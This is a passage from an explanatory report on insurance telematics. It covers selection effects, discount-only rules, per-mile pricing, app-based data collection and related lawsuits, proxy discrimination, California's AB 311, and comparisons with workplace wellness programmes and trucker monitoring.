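If a rule allows discounts but bans surcharges, an insurer can get around it by raising the starting price. In the earlier pricing example, drivers with scores of 85, 70 and 55 would pay $370, $500 and $675 if the insurer did not limit price changes. Under the ban, the insurer can set the starting price at $675 and offer discounts of 45%, 26% and nothing. All three drivers then pay what they would have paid before, but anyone who refuses monitoring pays $675, as much as the driver with the worst score.

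Peiris, Jeong and Zou (2025), in *Development of Telematics Safety Scores in Accordance with Regulatory Compliance*, studied a rule proposed in a New York State Assembly bill in the 2023–2024 session. It would have prohibited insurers from raising a driver's premium because of telematics data from the current policy period. They built the rule into the standard formula for claims by requiring that γ, the weight on the safety score s, not be positive. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, so the multiplier exp(γs) is never more than 1, and a score can lower the price but never raise it.

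They fitted the model to 90,000 synthetic policies and tested it on another 10,000, using two ways of calculating the score. Compared with traditional pricing, 46% of policyholders in the test data would pay more with one score and 31% with the other. Nobody received a surcharge, but the formula had to predict the right number of claims overall, so its starting level rose to offset the discounts. With the first score, the starting level was about 21 times as high as in the traditional model, and nearly everyone got a very large discount from that level.

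Peiris and colleagues then simulated what they call favourable selection, where safer drivers are more likely to sign up. They made policies with fewer claims more likely to enter the telematics group, and divided that group into quarters by safety score. When policies entered at random, some drivers paid more than the traditional price, and with one of the scores the whole less safe half did. As selection became stronger, prices fell sharply for the two less safe quarters and changed little for the safer two. In the most extreme case, prices were below the traditional price for every quarter with one score, and for all but the least safe quarter with the other.

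Under strong selection, even the worst scorers in the telematics group make few claims, so the insurer can offer real discounts without raising the starting price for the drivers it monitors. Peiris and colleagues conclude that the rule can work as intended when selection is strong enough.

That conclusion applies only to drivers who join. The traditional price in this comparison is based on all policyholders, and the researchers did not recalculate it for those who stayed out. If the drivers with few claims have joined, the rest make more claims than average, and an insurer that has to cover its costs will eventually raise their price. Strong selection therefore protects monitored drivers from a higher starting price but puts more upward pressure on the price for refusers, as in the five-driver example.

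The simulation also selected policies by their actual number of claims, which drivers can't know in advance, so real selection is probably weaker than in the extreme case. If it is, an insurer under a discount-only rule may well charge some monitored customers more than before.

### Charging by the mile

Unravelling may be more likely when insurers charge for distance, because drivers can estimate in advance whether they would save money. They can't do that with a driving score whose formula is secret.

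*Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance*, a preliminary draft by Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn (2019), uses data from MetroMile, an insurance start-up that typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. To avoid putting off people who sometimes take long trips, MetroMile did not charge for miles beyond 250 in a day, or 150 in some states. The data cover 6,970 vehicles in four states up to April 2015. Some belonged to "testers", who had the tracking device but kept their conventional insurance. Many testers later became customers, so the researchers could compare their driving before and after they started paying by the mile.

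The selection effect was strong. About 73% of Californian drivers drove more than the average MetroMile customer. The draft is inconsistent about how far customers drove. It gives 25.1 miles a day for MetroMile drivers in California, only 9% below the state average, but uses 14.3 miles to calculate customers' savings. The lower figure fits the ranking better. At that distance, a customer would pay about $670 a year, compared with roughly $1,100 for conventional insurance.

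Testers did not drive less once they became customers and were charged by the mile. Their trips got about 3% shorter, but they took more of them, and their total driving rose by about 7%. They may have spent some of the savings on extra travel, or become customers because they expected to drive more. They may also have cut back when they first got the device and then returned to normal, in which case the comparison would miss the earlier reduction. These were very early customers, including friends and family of the company's employees, so the result may not apply to everyone.

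Berry and colleagues then simulated how the whole market could change. They divided drivers into low, medium and high mileage and assumed that premiums for each type of insurance exactly cover its claims. At the start, most people avoid per-mile insurance even when it would save them money, because it is unfamiliar and switching is a nuisance. They assumed this reluctance disappears steadily over ten years. Low-mileage drivers switch first, which raises the average mileage of the drivers who keep conventional insurance. Conventional insurance then becomes more expensive, and more drivers leave. By the tenth year, nearly 80% have switched.

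The simulation shows that distance pricing could unravel conventional insurance if people chose purely on price. This result depends entirely on an assumed fall in people's reluctance to switch, so it doesn't show that they will choose that way. Jin and Vasserman's figure of $284 suggests that this reluctance is large. If conventional insurance did unravel, someone who needs to drive 60 miles to work would also pay more without having done anything careless.

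### Scores from cars and phone apps

In all these models, drivers decide whether the insurer sees their data, but that is no longer always the case. Arity, a data company that Allstate founded, describes the change in *How has auto insurance telematics evolved*. It says earlier programmes had two drawbacks: drivers had to opt in after becoming customers, and building up a record took time. What Arity calls "Telematics 2.0" uses data from other companies' phone apps, so an insurer can consider someone's driving when it first quotes a price. Arity advertises this as protection against adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy insurance that doesn't price their risk.

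A driver can refuse an insurer's own programme and still have their driving affect the quote. Arity states that app users "have opted in to share their data". Texas disputes this in a lawsuit its attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed against Allstate, Arity and related companies on January 13, 2025.

In *Texas v. Allstate*, the state alleges that Allstate and its subsidiary Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to include their tracking software (Syed, 2025). The apps included Life360, Routely and Fuel Rewards, which already used people's location for their own features. The software allegedly collected location and motion-sensor data from phones without alerting users. Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025) reports the state's claim that the database covers more than 45 million people and that insurers used it to justify raising premiums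 or refusing cover. Allstate told InsuranceNewsNet (*Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*) that Arity acts only after consumers "consent in a simple and transparent way".

The reported rulings concern where Texas can sue and do not decide whether drivers consented. In April 2025 a trial judge held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corp., which is neither based nor incorporated in Texas, or over a related company, Arity 875, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed the ruling on Arity 875. In the latest reported step, a hearing on May 21, 2026, the appeals judges seemed divided and the chief justice was sceptical of the company's argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

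General Motors (GM) has settled a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2025 the FTC accused the carmaker and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling location and driving data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. The complaint alleged that a misleading sign-up process enrolled people in OnStar and its Smart Driver feature, and that GM did not clearly disclose what data the feature collected or that the company sold it.

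The FTC made the order final on January 14, 2026. For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on people for lenders, insurers and others. For 20 years it must, with some exceptions, get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars. It must also let drivers get a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of the collection. The order binds only GM and OnStar, so it does not stop insurers from buying similar data from other companies.

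### Sorting drivers without changing how they drive

Data collected without drivers' knowledge has advantages for an insurer because drivers can't sign up selectively, avoid the device on a bad day or drive more gently to improve their score. The record is therefore closer to how they usually drive, without the distortion that Lee and colleagues found in the car-rental experiment.

But the same ignorance rules out the monitoring effect. Jin and Vasserman note that data collection can give drivers an incentive only if they know about it. Someone who doesn't know that an app records hard braking has no reason to leave more space because of it. An insurer can use a hidden score to identify risky drivers and charge them more, but the score can't make them drive more safely. It might still reduce crashes indirectly if a high quote led someone to give up their car.

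A score that drivers do not know about loses most of the benefit of monitoring and mainly divides the same costs differently between them. In Jin and Vasserman's model, removing the effect of safer driving cuts the programme's total gain from $13.3 to $4.8 a year per driver, so most of the gain came from drivers who knew about the device and drove more carefully. Sorting drivers changed little about what they bought, with the average amount of cover rising by only 0.28%.

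Hidden scores are also harder to correct. People who don't know they have a score can't report that they were passengers on a trip, so they may pay more for insurance because of a friend's driving.

Drivers can agree to data collection without understanding or remembering it. According to Technology Law's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*, consumers often did not realise that GM had enrolled them or would share their data. Someone who accepted a location-sharing app's terms two years ago may have given valid legal consent, but they won't slow down for a score they have forgotten. To change how people drive, a company has to tell them that it is scoring them, which behaviours count and what they stand to gain. It then has to deal with drivers who refuse or game the score.

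## Does scoring behaviour reduce discrimination or move it?

Driving data can reduce an insurer's need to use age and sex as rating factors. The evidence that it can replace credit history and postcode is much weaker. A driving score can also create new disparities, because it depends on when and where people drive as well as how carefully.

### The case for replacing traditional factors

Insurers use traditional factors because they predict claims, but drivers can't change their age, and credit history has no obvious connection with driving. Some factors also correlate with race. *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness* (Boucher and Pigeon, 2024) gives the example of redlining. The US Federal Housing Administration graded neighbourhoods by desirability to decide who could get mortgage insurance, and the lowest grade went mainly to neighbourhoods where minorities lived. Congress outlawed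 the practice in 1968, but using postcodes to price motor insurance can still divide people in a similar way, even if the insurer never records race. Lawyers say a rule has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but harms a protected group more than others.

Telematics measures driving directly. If young men pay more because many of them speed, an insurer that records speed can charge the higher price only to those who speed.

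This argument has the most support in the case of sex. Montana banned insurers from using it in 1985, several other US states followed, and the European Union did the same in 2012. Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín concluded in a 2016 study, summarised by Boucher and Pigeon, that insurers don't need to distinguish between men and women if telematics provides enough information on driving habits. They used survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as an accident. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

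If men drive further than women, they will still pay more on average when the price is based on distance. But a man who drives little will no longer pay for the mileage of other men.

### Why removing a factor is not enough

When an insurer removes a sensitive factor from its formula, the remaining factors can act as proxies for it. In this invented example, drivers in group A cost $400 a year to insure and drivers in group B cost $500, wherever they live. The north and south of a city have equal numbers of drivers, and group A makes up 80% of drivers in the north and 20% in the south.

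| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Premium if the model never sees the group | $420 | $480 |
| Premium if the model accounts for the group, then charges both groups alike | $450 | $450 |
| Difference | −$30 | +$30 |

Neighbourhood has no effect on risk here, but a model that isn't given the group uses neighbourhood as a proxy for it, so everyone in the south pays $60 more than everyone in the north. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) calls the difference in the bottom row "proxy vulnerability". The paper includes a case study of about 768,000 vehicles and a method for finding the customers most affected by unfair pricing. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, published a later version as *Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination* (2026).

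A driving score could play the same part as the neighbourhood in this example. To find out, an insurer needs to know which group each customer belongs to, and insurers often have no data on race.

### Testing the replacement on a Canadian insurer's data

Boucher and Pigeon, also writing for the Casualty Actuarial Society, tested whether telematics could replace five factors: age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory. Their data came from a major Canadian insurer. To protect customers' confidentiality, they worked mainly with 100,000 synthetic policies, generated by computer to resemble the real ones, and checked their results on the insurer's records.

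They first built models that predicted claims without the five sensitive factors, using ordinary factors such as the age of the car and telematics measures such as daily mileage, days of use, hard braking and fast turns. Then they checked whether adding each sensitive factor improved the predictions. If young drivers still made more claims than the model predicted, for example, the driving data had not captured everything that age predicts.

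Bender (2025), in *A Telematics Case Study*, a presentation by an actuary at the society, sorts the results by whether the insurer's own data confirmed them:

| Factor | Effect of adding telematics, synthetic data | Confirmed on the insurer's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lost most of its predictive weight | Yes |
| Marital status | Lost most of its predictive weight | Yes |
| Sex | Lost some weight | Yes |
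| Territory | Lost most of its predictive weight | No |
| Credit score | Lost some weight | No |

Age is the only factor that the driving data clearly succeeded in replacing. It was one of the strongest predictors before the researchers added that data. Sex had almost no weight to begin with, because men and women in the synthetic data made claims at nearly the same rate. Marital status also had little weight, so replacing either factor does little for fairness.

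The telematics measures that replaced age probably reflected how much people drove more than how well they drove. Boucher and Pigeon found that age was related to how people used their cars, such as the number of days a week they drove. They also found that hard braking and acceleration were barely correlated with any of the sensitive factors, and they warn that driving quality may not be able to replace those factors.

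The synthetic data also made claims look easier to predict than they were. The more flexible of Boucher and Pigeon's two types of model, a machine-learning method called XGBoost, reduced a standard measure of error in claim counts by 31% on the synthetic data compared with predicting the average, but by only 11% on the insurer's records. They could not explain the gap, though they had warned that synthetic data might favour models similar to the technique that created it. The results on real records are therefore more trustworthy for credit and territory.

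Those results make sense because a credit score may predict claims for reasons that a motion sensor can't detect. Boucher and Pigeon mention that people with better credit may more easily get newer cars with better safety features. Territory reflects theft, weather and other drivers, none of which depends on how gently a customer brakes. The study did not use detailed location data, which might replace territory more successfully but would also show which neighbourhoods a driver lives and works in.

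Only 10% to 15% of the insurer's customers had chosen telematics, and an unusually high proportion of them were risky drivers. Boucher and Pigeon explain that insurance in Ontario is expensive, so people with high premiums are keen to get any discount. Jin and Vasserman's American programme attracted safer drivers, so the results might differ for that programme. The data also did not include race, so the study can't show whether telematics would narrow racial gaps in prices.

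Even where driving data makes a factor almost unnecessary, an insurer may keep it, because a slight improvement in prediction is still worth something.

### Do people with poor credit brake harder?

Some insurers have used telematics to defend the traditional factors. *Behavioral Validation of Auto Insurance Rating Variables* (Hartwig and Gordon, 2021) compared hard braking across groups of US drivers who had volunteered for monitoring between January 2017 and June 2019. Hartwig is a finance professor, and Gordon is an executive at the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the insurers' trade group that published the paper. The table compares each group with the average for all monitored drivers.

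| Drivers | Hard braking | Claim costs |
|---|---|---|
| In the most densely populated areas | 10% more | 20% higher |
| In the least densely populated areas | 20% less | 20% lower |
| Single | 10% more | 15% higher |
| Married | 10% to 15% less | 20% lower |
| With less education | 5% more | 5% to 10% higher |
| With more education | At least 5% less | 5% to nearly 20% lower |

Drivers with poor credit braked hard more often, as did drivers in occupations with high claim costs. Claim costs were about 28% above average for drivers with the worst credit-based insurance scores and about 30% below average for those with the best.

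Hartwig and Gordon conclude that these factors predict risky driving and that regulators should let insurers keep using all of them. But the same figures could also mean that hard braking partly measures people's circumstances. Equally careful drivers have to stop suddenly more often in heavy traffic than on an empty road. Hartwig and Gordon explain the differences between occupations by patterns of travel. Estate agents, for example, drive often and to unfamiliar places, while teachers take the same route every day. If people with poor credit are more likely to live in dense areas, some of their extra braking may come from the traffic. The paper describes no adjustment for this, so it can't separate the two explanations.

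The argument for keeping credit scores has another problem. If braking and similar behaviour explained the whole link between credit and claims, an insurer could measure the behaviour and stop using credit. If they explain only part of it, something else about people with poor credit raises their costs, and the braking figures don't justify charging for that. An insurer could reasonably reply that it still needs credit scores for customers who refuse monitoring, but that doesn't justify using them for customers who accept it.

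Boucher and Pigeon's finding that braking was barely correlated with credit and the American figures can both be true, because braking varies enormously between individuals. A group can average 5% or 10% more hard braking even though group membership barely predicts how any one person drives. Canadian insurers also use ordinary lending scores, while American insurers use scores designed to predict claims.

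### How work, streets and phones affect a score

In 2026 a coalition of consumer and privacy groups opposed AB 311, a California bill that would have allowed insurers to use telematics. The groups argued that telematics could disadvantage poorer and minority drivers in several ways. CalMatters' page tracking the bill, *AB 311* (2026), includes legislative analyses that quote their arguments.

The coalition cites a 2021 Consumer Reports investigation, which found that nearly all of the ten largest insurers' programmes penalised driving late at night or early in the morning. The coalition argues that people who have to drive at those hours are disproportionately Black, Latino and on low incomes, and that they don't choose when they commute. It also says that scores for abrupt braking and for speed relative to traffic penalise driving on dense city streets.

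Other drivers may not get a score at all. Older and cheaper cars are less compatible with telematics devices, and people on low incomes are less likely to own a suitable phone. Insurers replied that nine in ten Americans have a smartphone and that many companies offer a plug-in device to the rest. This answers much of the concern about phones, but people without a smartphone are probably poorer than average, and a plug-in device doesn't help if their car is too old for it. Drivers who can't join may also pay more, because prices for unmonitored drivers can rise when safer customers switch to monitoring.

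Wealthier people aren't always more likely to join. The Canadian drivers who joined to reduce high premiums were under more financial pressure to accept monitoring than people who could easily afford to refuse. So a programme can reach poorer drivers and still be a worse deal for them, because they are less free to keep their data private.

### When an accurate price is unequal

Night driving shows how a price can be accurate and still fall harder on one group. Suppose that a mile driven at night is three times as risky as a mile driven by day. Group A drives 5% of its miles at night, and group B, which includes many shift workers, drives 25%. Both groups drive the same total distance and are equally careful at any given hour. (The numbers are invented.)

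| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from day miles | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Risk from night miles | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Group B's accurate price is 1.50/1.10 ≈ 1.36 times group A's. If group A pays $500 a year, group B pays $682, although the two groups drive equally well.

An insurer could ignore the time of day. If the groups are the same size, both would then pay for the average risk of 1.30. Group A would pay 18% more than its own risk justifies, and group B would pay 13% less. Someone has to cover the cost of night crashes, and insurers can't determine who should by collecting better data.

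A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an objection to risk-based pricing that applies even to factors that truly cause a risk, when society has chosen to share that risk among everyone. Most countries, for example, ban the use of genetic data in health insurance. A legislature could treat the risk of working nights the same way. The case for doing so is stronger than for speeding, because most drivers can slow down. A nurse can't move a hospital's night shift, so charging the nurse more does little to prevent crashes.

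The price may also overstate the risk of some drivers in group B. Night miles might be three times as risky on average partly because some people drive home drunk. If group B's sober commuters face only 1.5 times the daytime risk at night, their total risk is 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125, and a price based on 1.50 overcharges them by a third. Better measurement would then lower their price. The real penalty for night driving may also be smaller than in this example, as it was in Henckaerts and Antonio's Belgian data.

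### Speeding tickets and recorded speed

Whether telematics is fairer also depends on what it replaces. Insurers commonly charge more after a speeding ticket, and whether a driver gets one depends on the police as well as on their driving.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded speeds with tickets for 222,838 drivers who worked through the ride-hailing app Lyft in Florida. The app sent each driver's location every ten seconds, and the data run from 2017 to 2020, according to Beckwith's *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*. The researchers matched these data with the state's records of speeding violations. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (Knox and Mummolo, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, identifies the police force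 as the Florida Highway Patrol.

Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offences explained this, and they conclude that hostility towards minorities is the likely cause. The data can't show officers' motives directly, but because the study compared drivers at the same speed, faster driving can't explain the gap.

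The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, points out that this bias can carry over into insurance prices. Suppose 10 in every 100 white drivers have a ticket and each ticket adds $200 to the premium (invented numbers). White drivers would pay an average of $20 extra in premiums because of tickets, and minority drivers who drive at the same speeds would pay about $25 to $27 extra. An insurer that based prices on recorded speed instead of tickets would remove that gap. The institute also warns that the results may not apply beyond Lyft drivers in Florida.

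Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, similarly compared neighbourhoods in ten US cities. They used about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers and records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops. The share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit had almost no correlation with the share of residents who were not white (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). But after the researchers allowed for speeding, areas where 75% of residents were not white had about 20% more speeding stops than areas where 75% were white. This is an average, and the pattern varied a good deal between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, the police concentrated on areas with more minority residents, while in Houston they concentrated on whiter ones.

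The study compares neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show how fast drivers of different races drive. Three of its six authors worked for Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which benefits if insurers use driving data. Still, both studies suggest that recorded speed is a fairer basis for a price than speeding tickets. They don't support the same conclusion for hard braking or night driving, which may depend more on where people live and work. A telematics score that combines these measures with speed could therefore correct one disparity and add another.

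### California's AB 311

In 2026, California had to consider whether scoring behaviour would reduce discrimination or move it. Proposition 103, which the state's voters approved in 1988, requires motor insurers to base prices mainly on driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order. State regulations define the safety record by traffic convictions and at-fault crashes on file with the Department of Motor Vehicles, so insurers can't use telematics to set prices.

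California Assembly Member McKinnor's AB 311 would have changed this. It began in January 2025 as a bill to let tenants take in people at risk of homelessness, but by June 2026 it had become the *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026*. The July 9 version would have let drivers choose telematics to establish their safety record. Insurers could not have required it or penalised customers who declined. They could have collected data only on speed, dangerous abrupt braking, complete stops at signs and red lights, and frequent lane changes, and would have had to delete it after setting a rating.

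The July version also banned insurers from collecting the time of driving or the car's location. Banning the collection of driving times addressed the objection about night shifts. But without the location, an insurer would find it hard to tell whether the driver is obeying the local speed limit or has reached a stop sign. The bill still allowed scoring for abrupt braking, so the objection about dense streets remained.

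Some of its consumer protections would also have made gaming easier. Insurers would have had to accept customers' corrections to trip data from a phone, though they could have moved anyone who repeatedly made fraudulent requests back to ordinary pricing. After at least 30 days, drivers could also have reviewed their data and, one time only, asked the insurer to delete it and start again. That would have helped someone who had an unusual month, but it would also have given everyone a second chance to produce a good record.

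Supporters, including road safety groups and insurers' associations, argued that 49 other states already allowed telematics, that feedback makes people drive more safely, and that research had found similar improvements across age, sex and race. The bill cited Cai and colleagues as evidence that a record based on traffic stops can be unfair.

Consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the bill, and the California Department of Insurance opposed it unless amended. The bill stated that telematics data "shall not be used as a proxy for anything else", which the department called vague and unenforceable. According to the analyses on CalMatters, the department's staff had documented many cases in which neutral-looking criteria had a disparate impact, including the use of local voter registration rates as a proxy for race or citizenship.

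Secrecy was one of three main objections in the Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026), a letter dated August 5. Insurers would have had to give their scoring models to the state's insurance commissioner, but the public could not have seen anything that counted as a trade secret. Another objection was that, after the first policy term, an insurer could have used telematics to decide whether a customer kept California's 20% good-driver discount, so someone with no crashes or tickets could have lost it. Such a driver could presumably have returned to ordinary pricing, since participation was voluntary.

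The third objection was that the bill did not require disparate impact testing. The federation wants insurers to check whether their algorithms give protected groups less access or higher prices, and to work to remove any disparities. An insurer would first need to know or estimate its customers' race. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict race from names, home locations and profile pictures, so estimation is possible, but it raises its own privacy problems. The insurer could then compare prices between groups, check whether what each group pays matches its claims, and look for a formula that predicts claims about as well but narrows the price gap.

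In the night-driving example, such a test would show that the 36% difference in price matched the difference in risk. Regulators would then have to decide whether to allow it. AB 311 would have let the commissioner suspend programmes that made prices "unfairly discriminatory", but in insurance that phrase usually means charging different prices for the same risk. A price difference that reflects a real difference in risk would normally be allowed, even if some groups paid much more than others.

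The Senate Insurance Committee approved an earlier version of AB 311 by five votes to none. On August 13, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill without sending it to the full Senate for a vote.

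## Do monitoring schemes in health and at work show the same pattern?

As with telematics, people in health and workplace schemes change the behaviour that someone rewards or enforces, and voluntary schemes attract people who already behave well. The relative size of these two effects varies a great deal between schemes. In the best-measured health scheme, the whole difference between participants and other employees seems to come from who joined.

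### A wellness programme that attracted healthy people

Workplace wellness programmes offer employees health checks, advice and activities, often with a cash reward or cheaper health insurance. They cover more than 50 million US workers. Many studies have found that participants have lower medical costs, but most compared people who joined with people who didn't. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif ran a randomised experiment at the University of Illinois, then also compared participants with non-participants among the same employees.

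In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 employees to complete a survey, and 4,834 did. They randomly chose 3,300 of these to be offered a two-year programme and kept the other 1,534 as a control group. The programme began with a physical health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, after which each participant got a score card with suggested improvements. Participants could then join activities such as classes on chronic disease. Participants did all this during paid working time and could earn between $50 and $650 for completing everything.

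In the first year, 56% of those offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire. In the 13 months before the study, their medical costs were $115 a month lower than those of employees who declined, against an average of $479. They had also used the campus gym more and were much more likely to have entered a local running event. The programme could not have caused these differences, because it had not started.

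The usual comparison sets participants against employees who declined. The randomised comparison sets everyone who got the offer against the control group, then scales up the difference because only 56% took part. For example, employees with the offer visited the gym on 0.062 fewer days a year than the control group:

−0.062 / 0.56 ≈ −0.11 days a year per participant

This assumes that the offer made no difference to people who turned it down. The table shows both comparisons for the first year, with and without adjustments for employees' earlier health, habits, jobs and so on.

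| Difference for participants | Usual comparison | Usual, adjusted | Randomised | Randomised, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Days at the gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Share entering the 2017 running event, percentage points | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

None of the randomised results is statistically different from zero. An employer with only the usual comparison would have concluded, even after careful adjustment, that the programme saved more than $1,200 a year per participant. The adjusted randomised estimate has a 95% confidence interval from a saving of $64 a month to an extra cost of $169 a month, so a modest saving is still possible, but not one as large as $104 a month.

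For telematics, Jin and Vasserman attributed about 64% of the gap in claims to monitoring. Here the best estimate is that the programme explains none of the gap in medical costs. Adjusting for differences between employees removed only about a quarter of that gap, even though the researchers had a long list of facts about each employee. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between telematics customers and other drivers, even when an insurer has allowed for age, car and postcode.

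Jones and colleagues checked 42 outcomes after a year and found significant changes in only two. More employees said they had had a health screening at some point, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. The increase in screening remained after two years, but there was no effect on medical costs, gym use or sick leave after 30 months. A separate trial by Song and Baicker, which randomised whole worksites, also found no effect on medical spending or employment after 18 months.

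The Illinois programme paid people for taking part, not for going to the gym or lowering their blood pressure, so it can't show how people respond when money depends on their daily behaviour, as it does in telematics. Jones and colleagues point to other experiments in which payments did increase exercise. They also suggest that smokers and people with high medical costs, who had the most to gain, may have been the ones who declined.

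The programme could still have been profitable without making anyone healthier. Jones and colleagues calculate that it would have covered its cost if it had raised the share of employees like the participants by 4.3 percentage points, through recruitment or retention. An insurer that attracts safe drivers benefits in the same way. But the programme had no detectable effect on who stayed at the university, and the researchers could not measure its effect on recruitment.

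Employees who declined to take part were also more likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of the workforce. If an employer funds wellness rewards by raising everyone else's insurance contributions, some of its lowest-paid staff will pay for them. Drivers who refuse to be scored can likewise end up funding discounts for those who agree.

### Exercise and the Apple Watch

Vitality, a programme run by the South African insurance group Discovery, is closer to telematics because it rewards recorded behaviour. Its life and health insurance customers who meet weekly exercise targets can earn coffee, cinema tickets or cheaper gym membership, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Some can also get an Apple Watch and pay it off by exercising. Those who exercise too little have to pay for the watch themselves, so they risk losing money rather than just missing a reward.

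Discovery commissioned the research organisation RAND Europe to evaluate the watch offer. RAND's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity* describes how researchers used the records of 422,643 members in the UK, the US and South Africa from 2015 to 2018 to compare members who took the watch with members who had only the ordinary rewards. Taking the watch was associated with about 34% more physical activity, or 4.8 extra active days a month, according to Muoio, in *RAND*. These figures imply that members started from about 14 active days a month (4.8/0.34), so many were already exercising regularly.

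Discovery had an interest in a good result, but the larger problem is that members chose whether to take the watch. Everyone in the comparison had joined a rewards programme, which removes some of the selection found in Illinois, but not all of it. A person about to train for a marathon could expect to get the watch almost free, while someone about to work long hours all winter could expect to pay most of the price. Comparing each person's activity before and after they got the watch would not fully solve this, because people may take it just when they have decided to get fit. Jin and Vasserman's study has a similar weakness if drivers sign up when they expect to drive less.

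The watch may also have changed the measurements. The World Economic Forum describes it as an accurate way to record activity. If a member used to rely on a phone and often left it on a desk, the watch would record walks the phone had missed, and recorded activity would rise even if the member moved no more than before.

The full report, *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018), correctly describes the result as an "association" in its subtitle. Members with the watch recorded more activity, but the data can't show how many of the 4.8 extra days the payments caused. In Illinois, the usual comparison showed a gap in gym visits of more than half the average number, while the randomised comparison showed almost no effect. The payments probably caused some of the Vitality increase, because members had money at stake every month and could easily see how to save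 it, but 34% is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

The World Economic Forum also notes that fewer of the members most at risk changed their behaviour, though those who did more than doubled their activity. Doubling is a smaller increase for someone who starts with two active days a month than for someone who starts with 14, and the figure covers only the members who changed. The low response among the most at-risk members matches Delgado and colleagues' experiment, in which the drivers who used their phones most did not cut back.

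### Truckers who kept to their hours and drove less safely

A compulsory scheme avoids the problem that volunteers may differ from other people. From December 18, 2017, the US government required nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic device instead of a paper log, which was easier to falsify. The limits on hours are meant to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. The Department of Transportation had estimated that electronic logs would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

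Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether this happened. They used records of four million roadside inspections and all crashes serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule barely affected them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a comparison group and measured how much more behaviour changed at smaller firms.

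Drivers broke the limits on hours much less often. Before the rule, 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers who own their trucks found an intentional violation, such as a false log. This fell to 8.0% when the rule took effect and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018, according to the researchers' earlier article in EHS Today, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019).

Over the same period, inspectors recorded more dangerous driving:

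| Type of firm | Change in weekly unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Independent owner-drivers | +43% (from 248 to 356) |
| Firms with two to six trucks | +19% |
| Large firms | +6.5% |

These are raw figures, and the change at large firms suggests that part of the increase would have happened anyway. In the final study, firms with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more for speeding, following too closely and similar offences.

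Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more. Once the device stopped them from hiding extra hours, they had to cover the same distance in less time or lose income. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for replacing one offence with another that is harder to detect. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms and may have risen, though that increase is much less certain than the increase in violations.

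The comparison depends on small and large firms facing similar conditions in 2018. If demand for freight grew faster for small firms, their drivers might have hurried even without the new devices. The researchers allowed for the total volume of freight and the number of registered carriers, but national figures can't fully capture differences between small and large firms. Violations are also recorded only when an officer stops a truck, so the counts depend on enforcement as well as driving.

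A telematics score that includes speed would avoid this gap, because drivers would lose points for hurrying. But the result shows that a monitored measure can improve by almost half without any improvement in the outcome it is supposed to protect. If an insurer scored only night driving, for example, its customers might rush to get home before the penalty began.

The rule also made other monitoring cheaper. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that, once companies had to buy the logging devices, employers and others used them as the basis for much broader surveillance of drivers. A trucker can refuse this surveillance only by leaving the job or finding an employer that monitors less, while most telematics customers can still buy ordinary insurance.

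### Kenyan minibuses and who sees the data

Privately owned minibuses called matatus carry most commuters in Nairobi. The owner usually hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target. The driver gives the owner that amount and keeps the rest, while the owner pays for repairs. This creates moral hazard, because a driver who takes a rough shortcut round a traffic jam can earn extra fares without paying for any damage to the minibus.

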